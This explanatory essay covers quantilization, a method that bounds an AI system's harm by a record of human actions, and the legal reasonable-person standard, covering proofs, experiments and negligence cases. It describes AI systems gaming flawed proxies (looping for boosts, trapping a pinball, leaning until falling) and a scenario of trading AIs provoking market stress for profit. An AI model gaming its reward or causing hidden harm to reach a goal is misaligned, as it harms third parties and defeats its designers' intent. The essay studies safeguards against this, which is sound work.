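# Human behavior baselines and the reasonable-person standard as limits on AI action

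## What does it mean to limit an AI by human conduct?

A human behavior baseline limits what an AI system may do based on what people do. A loose version lets the system do roughly what people do, while a stricter one allows only what a careful person would do. AI safety researchers have built statistical versions that bound how far a system's choices can drift from a record of human choices. The reasonable-person standard, which judges and juries use to decide whether someone was careless, is a much older limit of this kind, and some researchers now want to extend it to machines. Both approaches respond to the problem that nobody can list in advance everything a capable system ought not to do.

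### A trader with no regard for a crash

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, described this difficulty concisely in 2015. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether its trades crash the market.

The system is an expected utility maximizer. It estimates how much money each available action will bring on average and takes the action with the highest estimate. If that action is a scheme to set off a market panic and profit from the fall, the system will carry it out. This requires neither malice nor a malfunction, because the system's calculation leaves out the pensions and jobs lost when the market falls.

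A proxy utility is the score that designers give an AI to pursue, and it captures only part of what they want. Here, the proxy utility is money. The hidden cost of an action is the harm that the proxy utility leaves out, even if anyone could see that harm. If a trade earns its owner $1 million and destroys $50 million of other people's savings, the proxy utility is $1 million and the hidden cost is $50 million.

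Designers can add a penalty for crashes, but they would still have to anticipate false rumors, bribes to officials and every other lucrative scheme the system might find. The same problem occurs in much simpler systems. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases in which the stated objective left out part of what the designers wanted. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners raised its score by circling to hit one boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race, and simulated creatures that researchers evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over instead of walking.

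In May 2010 a large investor sold stock-index futures through an automated program. The program wasn't a maximizer. It followed a rule that paced its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that regulators found this selling had set off the crash. Waddell & Reed, which press reports named as the seller, said it had not intended to disrupt the market, and the crash could have happened without any such intent. A person working the same order by hand would probably have looked at the price and slowed down. But people also chose to run the program, so "what human traders do" already includes handing an order to a program that doesn't take price into account.

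The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a worse case than Taylor's accident. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that autonomous trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and then act to make stress more likely. The crash would be a means to profit, whereas in Taylor's example it is a side effect. The committee offered this as a scenario, when autonomous AI trading did not yet appear to be widespread.

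### Why human conduct is an attractive limit

Instead of trying to list every forbidden act, a designer can ask whether a person would do the thing at all. Records of human behavior can help answer that question. Brokers and exchanges, for example, hold years of records of what human traders did, and those records contain much that no employer wrote into a trader's instructions. Carey's proposal relies on the idea that human demonstrations of a task can convey what the stated goal leaves out.

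Society has also survived ordinary human conduct. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) argues from this that designers may forget some possible failure when they write the proxy utility, but they should not forget the mistakes that they themselves often make. If ordinary trading brought down the market every week, everyone would know, and the designers would have included a penalty for it. Any harm from ordinary conduct that the proxy utility misses should therefore be modest on average. This argument assumes that people notice the harm they do, which is reasonable for car crashes but not for damage that builds up over decades and that nobody traces to its source.

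Another consideration is whether people are familiar with the kinds of errors an AI makes. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) argues that evaluating a system requires looking at the kind of errors it makes as well as the number, including whether a person could understand an error, work around it and limit the damage. Colleagues know to check whether a tired clerk has swapped two digits, but they have no habit of checking for errors that no clerk would make. Rane also takes the small number of disputes that end in lawsuits as a sign that people's shared sense of reasonable behavior mostly works. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since lawsuits are expensive and many people with good claims never sue, but the point about familiar errors does not depend on it.

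Keeping a system close to human conduct rules out the good ideas that people would not have had, along with the bad ones. MIRI concedes that an agent that avoids extraordinary strategies loses some of the benefits of smarter-than-human AI and some of the risks. Rane makes an exception for programs that play Go or predict protein structures, provided that they stay within those tasks, because their whole value lies in solutions outside the human range.

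### Quantilization, negligence and custom

Taylor's proposal, quantilization, uses the probabilities of human actions to limit an AI. Designers start from a base distribution, which usually weights each possible action by how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy utility, then picks one at random from the top slice (the best tenth, say), in proportion to those weights. This keeps its expected hidden harm within a fixed multiple of what would result from sampling the base distribution directly.

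*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a heap of apples to illustrate why a system might pick an action at random even when it knows which one scores best. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can say which apple is rotten. A maximizer picks the shiniest apple, so if the rotten apple is the shiniest, the maximizer takes it every time.

A stock-market system that quantilized over human trades would mostly do the more profitable things that human traders already do. Engineered panics may be very profitable, but people attempt them so rarely that the system would seldom select one. MIRI describes this behavior as a compromise between a human and a maximizer, and stresses that much depends on how the designers specify the base distribution. The *Quantilization* reference entry on LessWrong, a web forum where researchers discuss such proposals, treats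 the idea more as a theoretical tool than as a design that engineers could readily build.

Negligence law uses human conduct differently, usually through someone's judgment after the harm has occurred. Justia's *401. Basic Standard of Care* gives California's definition of negligence, which is the failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm to oneself or others. A person can be negligent by doing something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or by failing to do something that such a person would do. Conduct is negligent if it falls below the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires in that situation.

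An injury alone does not prove negligence. Under *General Negligence and Causation* (2025), a model instruction for Massachusetts juries, the injured party must show that the defendant more likely than not failed to use reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. For example, a careful driver who hits a child nobody could have seen has not been negligent, however badly the child is hurt.

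The reasonable person in these definitions is hypothetical. Jurors imagine what a careful person in the defendant's position would have done, given factors such as how likely and how serious an injury was, and compare the defendant's conduct with that.

Lawyers may also point to custom, the usual practice of a trade or profession, as evidence of what care requires. But according to the third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, someone who complies with custom has behaved in an ordinary way, yet a court may still find them negligent (quoted in Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts).

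### What people do and what they ought to do

Ordinary conduct can differ greatly from careful conduct. Many drivers text at the wheel, for example, although a reasonable driver would not. Rane uses this case to show that the reasonable person is not the average person, who may occasionally take a risk that the reasonable person would find unjustifiable. California's rule for drivers also contains no exception for common habits. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) requires drivers to keep a lookout for pedestrians, obstacles and other vehicles, which a driver who is reading a phone is not doing.

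A limit based on human conduct can be a descriptive baseline, set by what people actually do, or a normative standard, set by what they ought to do, whether or not most of them do it. Quantilization over a record of human actions uses a descriptive baseline, and negligence law uses a normative standard. Holmes (1903) connected the two in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer*, writing for the US Supreme Court that what people usually do may be evidence of what they ought to do, but that reasonable prudence fixes the standard, "whether it usually is complied with or not."

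Suppose an engineer trains a driving system on recordings of ordinary motorists, some of whom braked late and drifted across the lane because they were looking at their phones. A system that imitates these motorists faithfully will brake late and drift about as often as they did. It has done nothing wrong by the descriptive baseline, because it drives as people do. But a jury applying the reasonable-person standard could find the late braking negligent, and evidence that many other drivers brake late for the same reason would not help the defense much.

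A limit based on what people usually do can also count against conduct that a reasonable-person standard would allow. A driver who slows to walking pace past every parked ice cream truck, in case a child runs out, may be admirably careful but is certainly unusual. The base distribution gives this action a low weight, as it does driving on the sidewalk, because few people do either. In MIRI's medical example, a system with the goal of curing cancer might find that it can lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. A quantilizer would be unlikely to adopt this plan because people rarely do anything like it. The plan's wickedness doesn't affect its weight, so the protection would disappear if people commonly did such things.

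In practice the distinction is less clear than these cases suggest. Jurors base their idea of the reasonable person mostly on the people they have known and the lives they have led, and Rane compares that experience, as a crude analogy, to training data. Designers can choose whose actions go into the base distribution, and an engineer who records only driving instructors has made a judgment about good driving before computing any statistics. Still, I think it matters where the judgment is made, because a juror can reject a common practice, while a quantilizer has no way to reject anything that is both common in its base distribution and high in proxy utility.

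### Human faults and superhuman abilities

A baseline built from an accurate record of human conduct will include wrongdoing, because some traders spread rumors and some drivers text at the wheel. A quantilizer could even behave worse than the people in the record, since it favors actions with a high proxy utility and cheating often scores well. A normative standard such as reasonableness avoids this in principle, but people decide what counts as reasonable, and they have decided badly before. Rane notes that only a century or two ago, people would have considered it unreasonable for women to be lawyers.

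Human baselines may not suit an agent far more capable than a person. Even a blameless human record comes from people who tire, work one at a time and can usually do only so much damage before somebody stops them. Financial regulators have faced a related problem with many AI systems acting at once. Each system might trade much as a sensible human trader would, and the market could still fall. The Bank of England worried that firms with similar AI models would take similar positions and then sell together under stress, partly because a single institution may not account for the joint effect of everyone's trades. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (April 2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on this herding.

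Fair expectations also depend on ability. A person who fails to react within a tenth of a second has an excuse that a faster machine lacks. Rane accordingly holds that algorithms in criminal justice should meet at least the limits that bind people, and ideally many more. Anyone who sets such a limit has to pick a comparison class, such as average people, careful people, experts or other machines. A careful amateur is a sensible standard for a household robot but may be a poor one for a system that manages ten thousand portfolios at once.

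## What does quantilization guarantee?

Suppose designers have built a base distribution from the recorded conduct of a comparison class, such as experienced human traders. Quantilization then puts an upper bound on expected harm, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The proof takes only a few lines. But the bound is higher than informal descriptions suggest, and it depends on assumptions that can easily fail.

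### The definition and the proof

D(a) is the probability that the base distribution gives to an action a, and U(a) is the action's proxy utility. A q-quantilizer, where 0 < q ≤ 1, ranks actions from highest U to lowest and keeps actions from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. It then divides those probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. Each action it keeps therefore has probability D(a)/q, and every other action has probability 0.

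Sometimes the cutoff falls partway through an action's probability. If people make the best-scoring trade 4% of the time and the second-best 20% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer picks the best trade with probability 0.04/0.1, or 40%, and the second-best with the remaining 60%. When q is 1, nothing is cut off, so the quantilizer imitates people. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions people sometimes take.

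Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. However the ranking turns out, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, for every action a.

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which can be zero but never negative. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

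The left side is the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, which completes the proof. The proof doesn't depend on what c is, so the bound covers every possible hidden cost, including harms the designers never thought of.

### Up to ten times as harmful

This result guarantees that the system will be no more harmful than a person only when q is 1, which is imitation. According to MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper, a 0.1-quantilizer may cause up to 10 times as much harm, on average, as acting on the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer up to 100 times as much.

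In a simple example, human traders choose equally often among 1,000 trades. One is a huge sale that sets off a panic and destroys $1,000,000 of other people's savings, and the other 999 do no hidden harm. A human trader makes the panic trade once in 1,000 times, so the expected hidden cost is $1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer picks each of the 100 most profitable trades with a probability of 1%. If the panic trade is one of them, the expected hidden cost is $10,000, exactly the limit. Otherwise, it is zero. If the panic trade is the most profitable of all, a maximizer makes it every time and does $1,000,000 of damage.

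The limit is a multiple of the human figure, so it means little when the human figure is terrible. It is also an average, so it treats a certain loss of $10,000 the same as a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000, which may not satisfy people who worry mostly about rare catastrophes. But the same proof also limits probabilities. If c(a) is the chance that action a causes a market crash, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most 1/q times the human chance. If a human trader's decision has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of causing a crash, a 0.1-quantilizer's decision has at most a 1-in-100,000 chance. Wrongful acts can likewise become up to 1/q times as common as they are among humans.

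### Choosing q

A smaller q raises the average proxy utility but also loosens the limit on harm. The designers can count on the average proxy utility of the slice minus the highest hidden cost that the bound allows. The table below adds invented profits to the 1,000 trades.

| q | Trades in the slice | Average profit | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
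| 0.1 | 100 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | $60,000 | $100,000 | −$40,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | −$800,000 |

Of these four settings, 0.1 has the best guarantee. If all the trades earned about the same, imitation would be best, because selecting among them would add risk but little profit.

The designers can measure the profits but not the hidden costs. *Embedded Agency* raises this problem, asking how anyone would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. It also cautions that optimizing harder will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

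*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a numerical example to explain how training on a flawed reward can make a rare bad answer common. A model can give three answers to a prompt, which it gives 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that the third answer has a lot of, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the worst answer ranks first.

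With the same three answers and no selection, average acceptability is about 0.74. A 0.5-quantilizer gives the best answer 96% of the time and the worst answer 4% of the time, which raises the average to 0.88. When q is 0.1, average acceptability is 0.80, still better than no selection. It falls to 0.65 when q is 0.04, and when q is 0.02 the system gives the worst answer every time. The average reward rises at every step, from about 0.55 to 0.64, so an engineer who looked only at the reward would think each reduction in q had helped.

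The value of q can also be too large. The slice then fills with mediocre actions, and the system does hardly better than imitation, even if a smaller slice would have contained plenty of good and harmless ones. For some proxies, no value of q works. If only harmful actions score highly, a quantilizer will do badly at any setting that selects for high scores, and the designers need a different proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flawed rewards, makes the same point about current training methods. It recommends working on both the reward and the strength of optimization, because weaker optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward and even a better-shaped reward fails when optimization is too aggressive.

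One variant picks among actions that score within a set percentage of the best score, however few people take them. This avoids mediocre slices but is more likely to leave only harmful actions. Designers could also cap the proxy utility and make sure there is a safe way to reach the cap. For example, they could ask a system for a single paperclip, give no credit for a second, and leave wire and simple tools within its reach. If one safe plan reaches the cap, many similar plans probably do too, and the slice should contain many of them. This relies on people correctly judging that a safe plan exists, which is easier for making a paperclip than for a year of trading.

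### Why no other rule does better

Suppose the designers require the system's expected cost to be at most 10 times that of the base distribution, whatever the hidden cost is. Taylor also proved that, among all rules that meet this requirement, a 0.1-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility.

Suppose a rule makes some trade with more than 10 times the probability that people do. Nobody knows which trades carry the hidden cost, so that one trade could carry all of it. The rule's expected cost would then be more than 10 times the human figure, which breaks the requirement. So every acceptable rule must keep each trade's probability at or below 10 times its base probability. If people are equally likely to make any of 1,000 trades, the cap is 1% per trade. The most profitable rule under that cap puts 1% on each of the 100 best trades, which makes it a 0.1-quantilizer.

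An action that people never take has a base probability of zero, so the cap rules it out. Carey shows that a system that gives such an action any probability has no guarantee, since the action's hidden harm could be arbitrarily large without affecting the average harm of human actions. This is a problem for some common ways of combining imitation with optimization. A system that maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to the demonstrations usually settles on a single best action. When there are very many possible actions, the base probability of any one of them is close to zero, so the potential harm from always choosing one is enormous.

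The proof of optimality assumes that the designers know nothing about which actions have hidden harms, but they usually know something. If they have reason to suspect that the very highest-scoring actions are harmful, they can cut off the top of the ranking as well as the bottom. In the three-answer example, discarding the top 2% before quantilizing with a q of 0.4 leaves only the best answer. A designer who knows that spreading false rumors is harmful should forbid it and keep quantilization for the harms that nobody has listed.

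### When hidden effects can be good

The proof of the bound multiplies an inequality by the hidden cost c(a), which works only if c(a) is never negative. But actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden costs. A broker who notices signs of fraud and calls the regulator does good that a profit score leaves out. A quantilizer that selects for profit will make fewer such calls than human brokers, and a bound on hidden costs alone doesn't cover this loss.

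Carey's 2019 paper allows for this by giving each action a hidden effect, positive or negative, and defining true performance as the proxy utility plus the hidden effect. The paper assumes only that the average hidden effect of the human demonstrations is no worse than some loss k. What a quantilizer can guarantee depends on how good or bad the hidden effect of a single action can be, which this assumption leaves open.

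If hidden effects can be arbitrarily bad but never good, the earlier result still holds. A q-quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy utility minus k/q. If actions can also have hidden benefits of up to b, the guarantee falls by a further b × (1 − q)/q, which is 9b for a 0.1-quantilizer. This is because hidden benefits can offset harm in the human average. In the example of the 1,000 trades, suppose 999 each bring a hidden benefit of $500 and the panic trade does $1,499,500 of damage. The human average is still a loss of $1,000, but a 0.1-quantilizer with the panic trade in its slice loses $14,500 on average, which is $4,500 more than the earlier limit.

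If instead there is a limit to how bad hidden effects can be but none to how good they can be, quantilization never has a better guarantee than the better of the two strategies it compromises between, imitation and maximizing. Suppose that no trade can do more than $2,000 of hidden harm and the most profitable trade earns $200,000. The designers should maximize, since they are sure to come out at least $198,000 ahead. If the possible harm is much larger, imitation has the better guarantee.

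If hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only imitating people has any guarantee, because any other rule takes some action more often than people do and another less often. Suppose people choose equally often between two actions, one with a hidden benefit of $1 billion and the other with a hidden cost of $1 billion. The human average is zero. If the harmful action scores slightly higher on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer picks it every time and loses $1 billion. The human average would still be zero if the amounts were in trillions, so it puts no limit on the quantilizer's loss.

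This last case is a serious problem for a general-purpose system, because ordinary human actions can have large effects, good and bad, that no score captures. Taylor was aware of this, and MIRI's announcement says that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The assumption that hidden effects are mostly harmful is easier to defend for a narrow task, such as placing a client's order, because the designers can write most of the benefits into the score and the main worry is what might go wrong.

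### Three experiments from 2019

Carey also tested quantilization in versions of three simulated games, each with a proxy that differed from the true goal. In Mountain Car, a car starts in a valley between two hills and should reach the finish line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy was its average forward lean. In the Atari game Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, which a player could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The true reward was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball this way.

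The human demonstrations were 901 recorded runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q (as low as 0.01), and trained a neural network to copy them. For comparison, one network copied all the runs, and another system learned to maximize the proxy reward.

The maximizers exploited the proxies in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the hopper leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true reward every time.

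The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better than the imitator, and quantilizers with larger q roughly matched it. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong. The results give somebody who already has a good imitator little reason to add selection by proxy.

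The pattern is also the reverse of what the theory predicted. Video Pinball was the only one of the three games in which the hidden effect could never be positive, so it was the only one where the quantilizers had a guarantee. Carey points out that the theory concerns an exact quantilizer with access to the base distribution, while the experiments had only samples of human play and networks that copied them imperfectly. Small samples may have mattered a lot. The top 1% was about 38 of the 3,835 Hopper runs but only about four of the 380 pinball games, which is very little to learn from. In Video Pinball, a smaller q did not even clearly increase the proxy score.

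These were small experiments with small networks, and larger ones have been slow to follow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a long report on safety methods for highly capable AI, lists quantilizers among the ways to limit how hard a system optimizes, and says that most of these approaches remain untested in frontier systems. It names one exception, a method that trains a system on short-term results together with an overseer's approval of each step. *MONA* (2025), which introduced that method, mentions quantilization only as an alternative. It also says that the right strength for a restraint on optimization is hard to judge when the overseer can't detect cheating. The same difficulty applies to choosing q.

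### Repeated choices

The bound so far assumes that the system makes only one choice. A trading system makes thousands, and the bound can become useless if the system quantilizes each choice separately.

Suppose a system makes five decisions in a row. At each one, human traders make a large sale 10% of the time, whatever they did before, and a large sale is the most profitable option. One such sale does no harm, but five in a row set off a panic that costs $1,000,000. Human traders make all five sales once in 100,000 times, for an expected hidden cost of $10. A system that 0.1-quantilizes each decision has only the large sale in its slice each time, so it always makes all five sales and sets off the panic. Quantilizing makes each sale 10 times as likely as it is for human traders, which makes the full run of five 100,000 times as likely.

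The system could instead rank complete five-step plans and quantilize once over those. It would then choose the five-sale plan at most 10 times as often as people do, or at most once in 10,000 times, and the expected hidden cost would be at most $100.

Quantilizing over whole plans is hard because the designers need a base distribution over entire plans, and the system has to predict how each plan would turn out. The factor of 10 also has to cover the whole plan. To quantilize separately on each of the 250 or so trading days in a year and still keep the overall factor at 10, designers would need a q of about 0.991 on each day. The system could then discard only the least profitable 0.9% of what people do, so it would be imitating people almost exactly.

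Quantilizing each decision separately is safe if the harms simply add up. If each large sale did $1,000 of damage regardless of the others, five human decisions would have an expected cost of $500, and five decisions by a 0.1-quantilizer would have an expected cost of at most $5,000. The factor stays at 10 because combining the sales causes no extra harm. That assumption seems fine for sorting mail but dangerous in a market, where the effect of one more sale depends largely on the size and timing of the others.

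One way around the compounding is to draw once and stick with the result. Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2017) analyzed such an agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. The agent's world has a fixed number of states, some of which display a false reward. The agent wanders at random until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those that displayed a high enough reward, goes there and stays. If 100 states display a high enough reward and two of the displays are false, the agent has a 2% chance of settling in a bad state, while a maximizer picks a false display whenever it is the highest. When corrupt states are a small enough fraction of the total, the agent's average performance over time gets close to the best possible. The base distribution is uniform over states, not based on human behavior. The result also covers only the long-run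 average, which a few bad visits during the wandering hardly affect. That guarantee would not be enough for an agent that could cause a real crash while exploring.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) is part of a more general treatment of repeated decisions. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the world moves from state to state depending on what an agent does. Each state has a known reward and may also have a hidden penalty. Both add up over time, with later moments counting for less. The designers supply a reference policy, such as a model of how people behave, and assume a limit on the average penalty it incurs.

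The task is to find the policy with the best worst case. In the worst case, the entire penalty falls on the state where the system spends the most time relative to the reference policy. For example, if human traders spend 0.2% of their time dangerously in debt, a system spends 2%, and no other state has a higher ratio, the system's worst-case penalty is 10 times the human average. The best policy maximizes its average reward minus a multiple of this highest ratio. It must also avoid every state that the reference policy never reaches.

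Here the limit applies to time spent in each state, so the factors from successive choices don't multiply as they do in the five-sale example. Kosoy also proved that linear programming can find the exact policy in polynomial time, so this kind of quantilization is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization in the same model.

The method needs a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which nobody has for a real market. Its guarantee also covers only harms that belong to particular states. To cover the panic in the five-sale example, each state would have to record how many large sales the system had just made. Otherwise, there would be no state to attach the penalty to.

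### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

According to an objection posted on LessWrong in 2021, a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer with limited output. If we draw strategies one at a time from the base distribution and number them, one from the top tenth will usually appear within the first 10 or 20 draws. A perfect maximizer that could only name one of these draws would therefore need just three or four bits of information (the answers to three or four yes-or-no questions) to do about as well as a 0.1-quantilizer, and about 10 bits to match a 0.001-quantilizer.

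The equivalence also holds in the other direction if the base distribution consists of random instructions. A strategy that takes 10 bits to write down will come up about once in 1,000 draws, so a quantilizer with a q of about 0.001 will find that strategy or something that scores at least as well. AI safety researchers had already considered controlling a powerful AI by restricting its output and mostly found the idea unsatisfactory. According to the objection, quantilization is the same idea in another form and should be rejected too.

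Whether a quantilizer can be both useful and safe depends on the base distribution. A humanoid robot that receives random motor commands will lie on the floor and twitch. To get coffee from random commands, the designers would need an extremely small q, and selection that strong could also produce dangerous behavior. But suppose people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed in making coffee about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts should make coffee more reliably than they do, and it uses only two bits of selection. A superintelligence that could affect the world only by choosing one of four ordinary human attempts to make coffee would have little opportunity to do harm.

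This reply seems correct for mild selection over human actions, but it means that all the safety comes from the base distribution and none from the algorithm. Each further bit of selection can double the expected hidden harm. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) concludes from a similar argument that quantilizing has little advantage over simply running a model that imitates the base distribution. Jermyn argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model underneath it to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, because finding an action in the top thousandth of the base distribution requires generating and evaluating roughly 1,000 candidates each time.

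The computation that quantilization requires is a real drawback, but the claim about danger is slightly overstated. The factor of 1/q describes the worst case, in which the most harmful actions are also the ones that score highest on the proxy. If harm is unrelated to profit, a 0.1-quantilizer does about as much hidden harm as people do and makes more money. Quantilization is useful to designers who believe their proxy is decent but don't want to rely on it entirely, because it usually improves on people and has a known limit on harm if the proxy turns out to be bad.

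A quantilizer may also hand its work to another system. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers when it improves itself or builds new agents. According to MIRI's announcement, a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. That is reassuring only where people rarely delegate in this way. If 1% of human traders hand their orders to a profit-maximizing program, and those traders earn the most, a 0.1-quantilizer will do the same 10% of the time.

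## What does the reasonable-person standard demand?

The reasonable person in negligence law is imaginary, so courts have to decide what that person is like without a base distribution to draw from. In 1837, a panel of English judges had to decide whether the reasonable person has the same capacity for judgment as the defendant.

### The hayrick

Menlove, a landholder in Shropshire, built a hay rick near the boundary of his land, not far from two cottages that Vaughan owned and rented out. Badly stacked hay ferments and can get hot enough to catch fire. According to the law report of *Vaughan v. Menlove*, people repeatedly warned Menlove of the danger over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said "he would chance it." He did cut a chimney through the rick as a precaution. The rick later burst into flames, possibly because of the chimney,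 and the fire spread through his barn and stables to the cottages and destroyed them.

The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to use the caution a prudent man would have used, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial. They argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, because a man should not be liable for the misfortune of limited intelligence. They also argued that prudence varies so much from person to person that nobody can say what ordinary prudence is.

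The judges rejected the lawyers' rule. Chief Justice Tindal thought that rule was the uncertain one, because it would make liability "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual." Juries had long applied the prudent-man test, without much trouble, to people who damaged or lost things they had borrowed.

Lawyers call this kind of standard external, or objective, because it lies outside the defendant's mind. Doing one's honest best is no defense. Holmes later justified this in *The Common Law* (1881) by arguing that people who live together have to give up some of their individual peculiarities, and that those who fall short of ordinary intelligence and prudence must bear the consequences themselves. The damage to Vaughan's cottages would have been the same whether Menlove was stupid or reckless.

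A jury might have found against Menlove even under the rule his lawyers wanted, because he understood the warnings well enough to gamble on them, and one of the judges inferred that he was thinking of his insurance. The external standard makes more difference to a farmer who listens to the warnings, sincerely believes they are foolish, and turns out to be wrong. The standard is hard on that farmer, who may have been incapable of doing better, but somebody has to bear the loss, and the neighbor had no say in how the hay was stacked.

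An external standard is also practical, because jurors can apply it by looking at the circumstances and at what the defendant did, without knowing much about what the defendant was thinking. That makes it usable, at least in principle, for machines. Rane wants AI researchers to adopt reasonable behavior as an explicit goal.

### The Hand formula

*Vaughan v. Menlove* established whose prudence counts but gave little guidance on how much prudence is enough. The best-known attempt to define that amount is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York.

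On January 4, 1944, a tug's deckhand and a harbormaster adjusted the lines that held a barge, the Anna C, to a Manhattan pier. Soon afterward, the barge broke loose with five others and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps arrived and could have kept the Anna C afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank. Its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss because the attendant was absent.

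Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Suppose it costs $20 to keep a bargee aboard for a working day. In a crowded harbor, an unattended barge has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking loose and sinking, causing a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is $50, so an owner who leaves the barge unattended to save $20 is negligent. In a quiet harbor where the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5, so the owner is not negligent in letting the bargee go ashore.

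This version assumes that the precaution removes the risk completely. Most precautions only reduce it, so economists compare the burden with the reduction in expected loss. If a bargee in the crowded harbor lowers the chance of a sinking from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, he saves $40 in expected loss and is still worth the $20 he costs. A second bargee who lowers it to 1 in 10,000 saves only another $5, so the owner can reasonably do without him. An owner can therefore also use the formula to decide when to stop adding precautions.

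Hand put no numbers into the formula. He ruled only that, in a busy wartime harbor, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away. The bargee in this case had made up a story, which the court took as evidence that he had no excuse. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Richard Posner, a judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, later built a general theory of negligence on Hand's few lines of algebra.

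A standard objection to the formula is that it puts a price on harm to other people. The owner of the cottages in *Vaughan v. Menlove* claimed they were worth £500. Suppose that taking down the rick would have cost Menlove £30, and that the chance of a fire was 5%. Counting only the cottages, the expected loss is £25, so the formula lets Menlove leave the rick standing. The two tenants, Thomas Ruscoe and Thomas Bickley, then face a 1-in-20 chance of losing their homes so that their neighbor can save £30. Defenders of the formula can reply that L should include the danger to the tenants' lives and the misery of homelessness, and that a rule which keeps total costs low benefits everyone in the long run. Critics still object that Menlove keeps the savings while the tenants bear the risk.

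Another objection is that jury instructions rarely, if ever, mention the formula, as Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) note in *The Nature of Reasonableness*. The third Restatement of Torts lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors in judging care, but does not adopt the formula. Jurors may still apply it without being told to. The legal scholar Stephen Gilles has suggested that a plain reasonable-person instruction may lead them to imagine somebody who would bear both the costs and the benefits of taking care.

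In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) tested this by having 99 US residents act as jurors in four invented cases. In each, a company had skipped a precaution that would have prevented an injury. One company had bought ordinary trucks for hauling chemicals instead of trucks with reinforced sides, which were expected to prevent $50,000 of harm. The reinforced trucks cost either $25,000 or $75,000 more, so under the Hand formula the company was negligent only at the lower price. Jaeger also varied whether 10% or 90% of others in the company's position would have taken the precaution.

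Participants found negligence 77% of the time when most other companies would have taken the precaution and 49% of the time when few would have. Whether the precaution was worth its cost had no significant effect, even in a second experiment with 111 people where it cost either nine times the expected harm or one-ninth of it.

Participants read a typical Delaware instruction that defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care," which may have pointed them toward what others do. But real jurors read similar words. Something besides custom and cost affected the verdicts, since 42% of participants found negligence even when few others would have taken the precaution and it wasn't worth the money. People can apply the formula if they have learned to. When Jaeger tried the materials on a small class of law-and-economics students, nearly all of them applied it.

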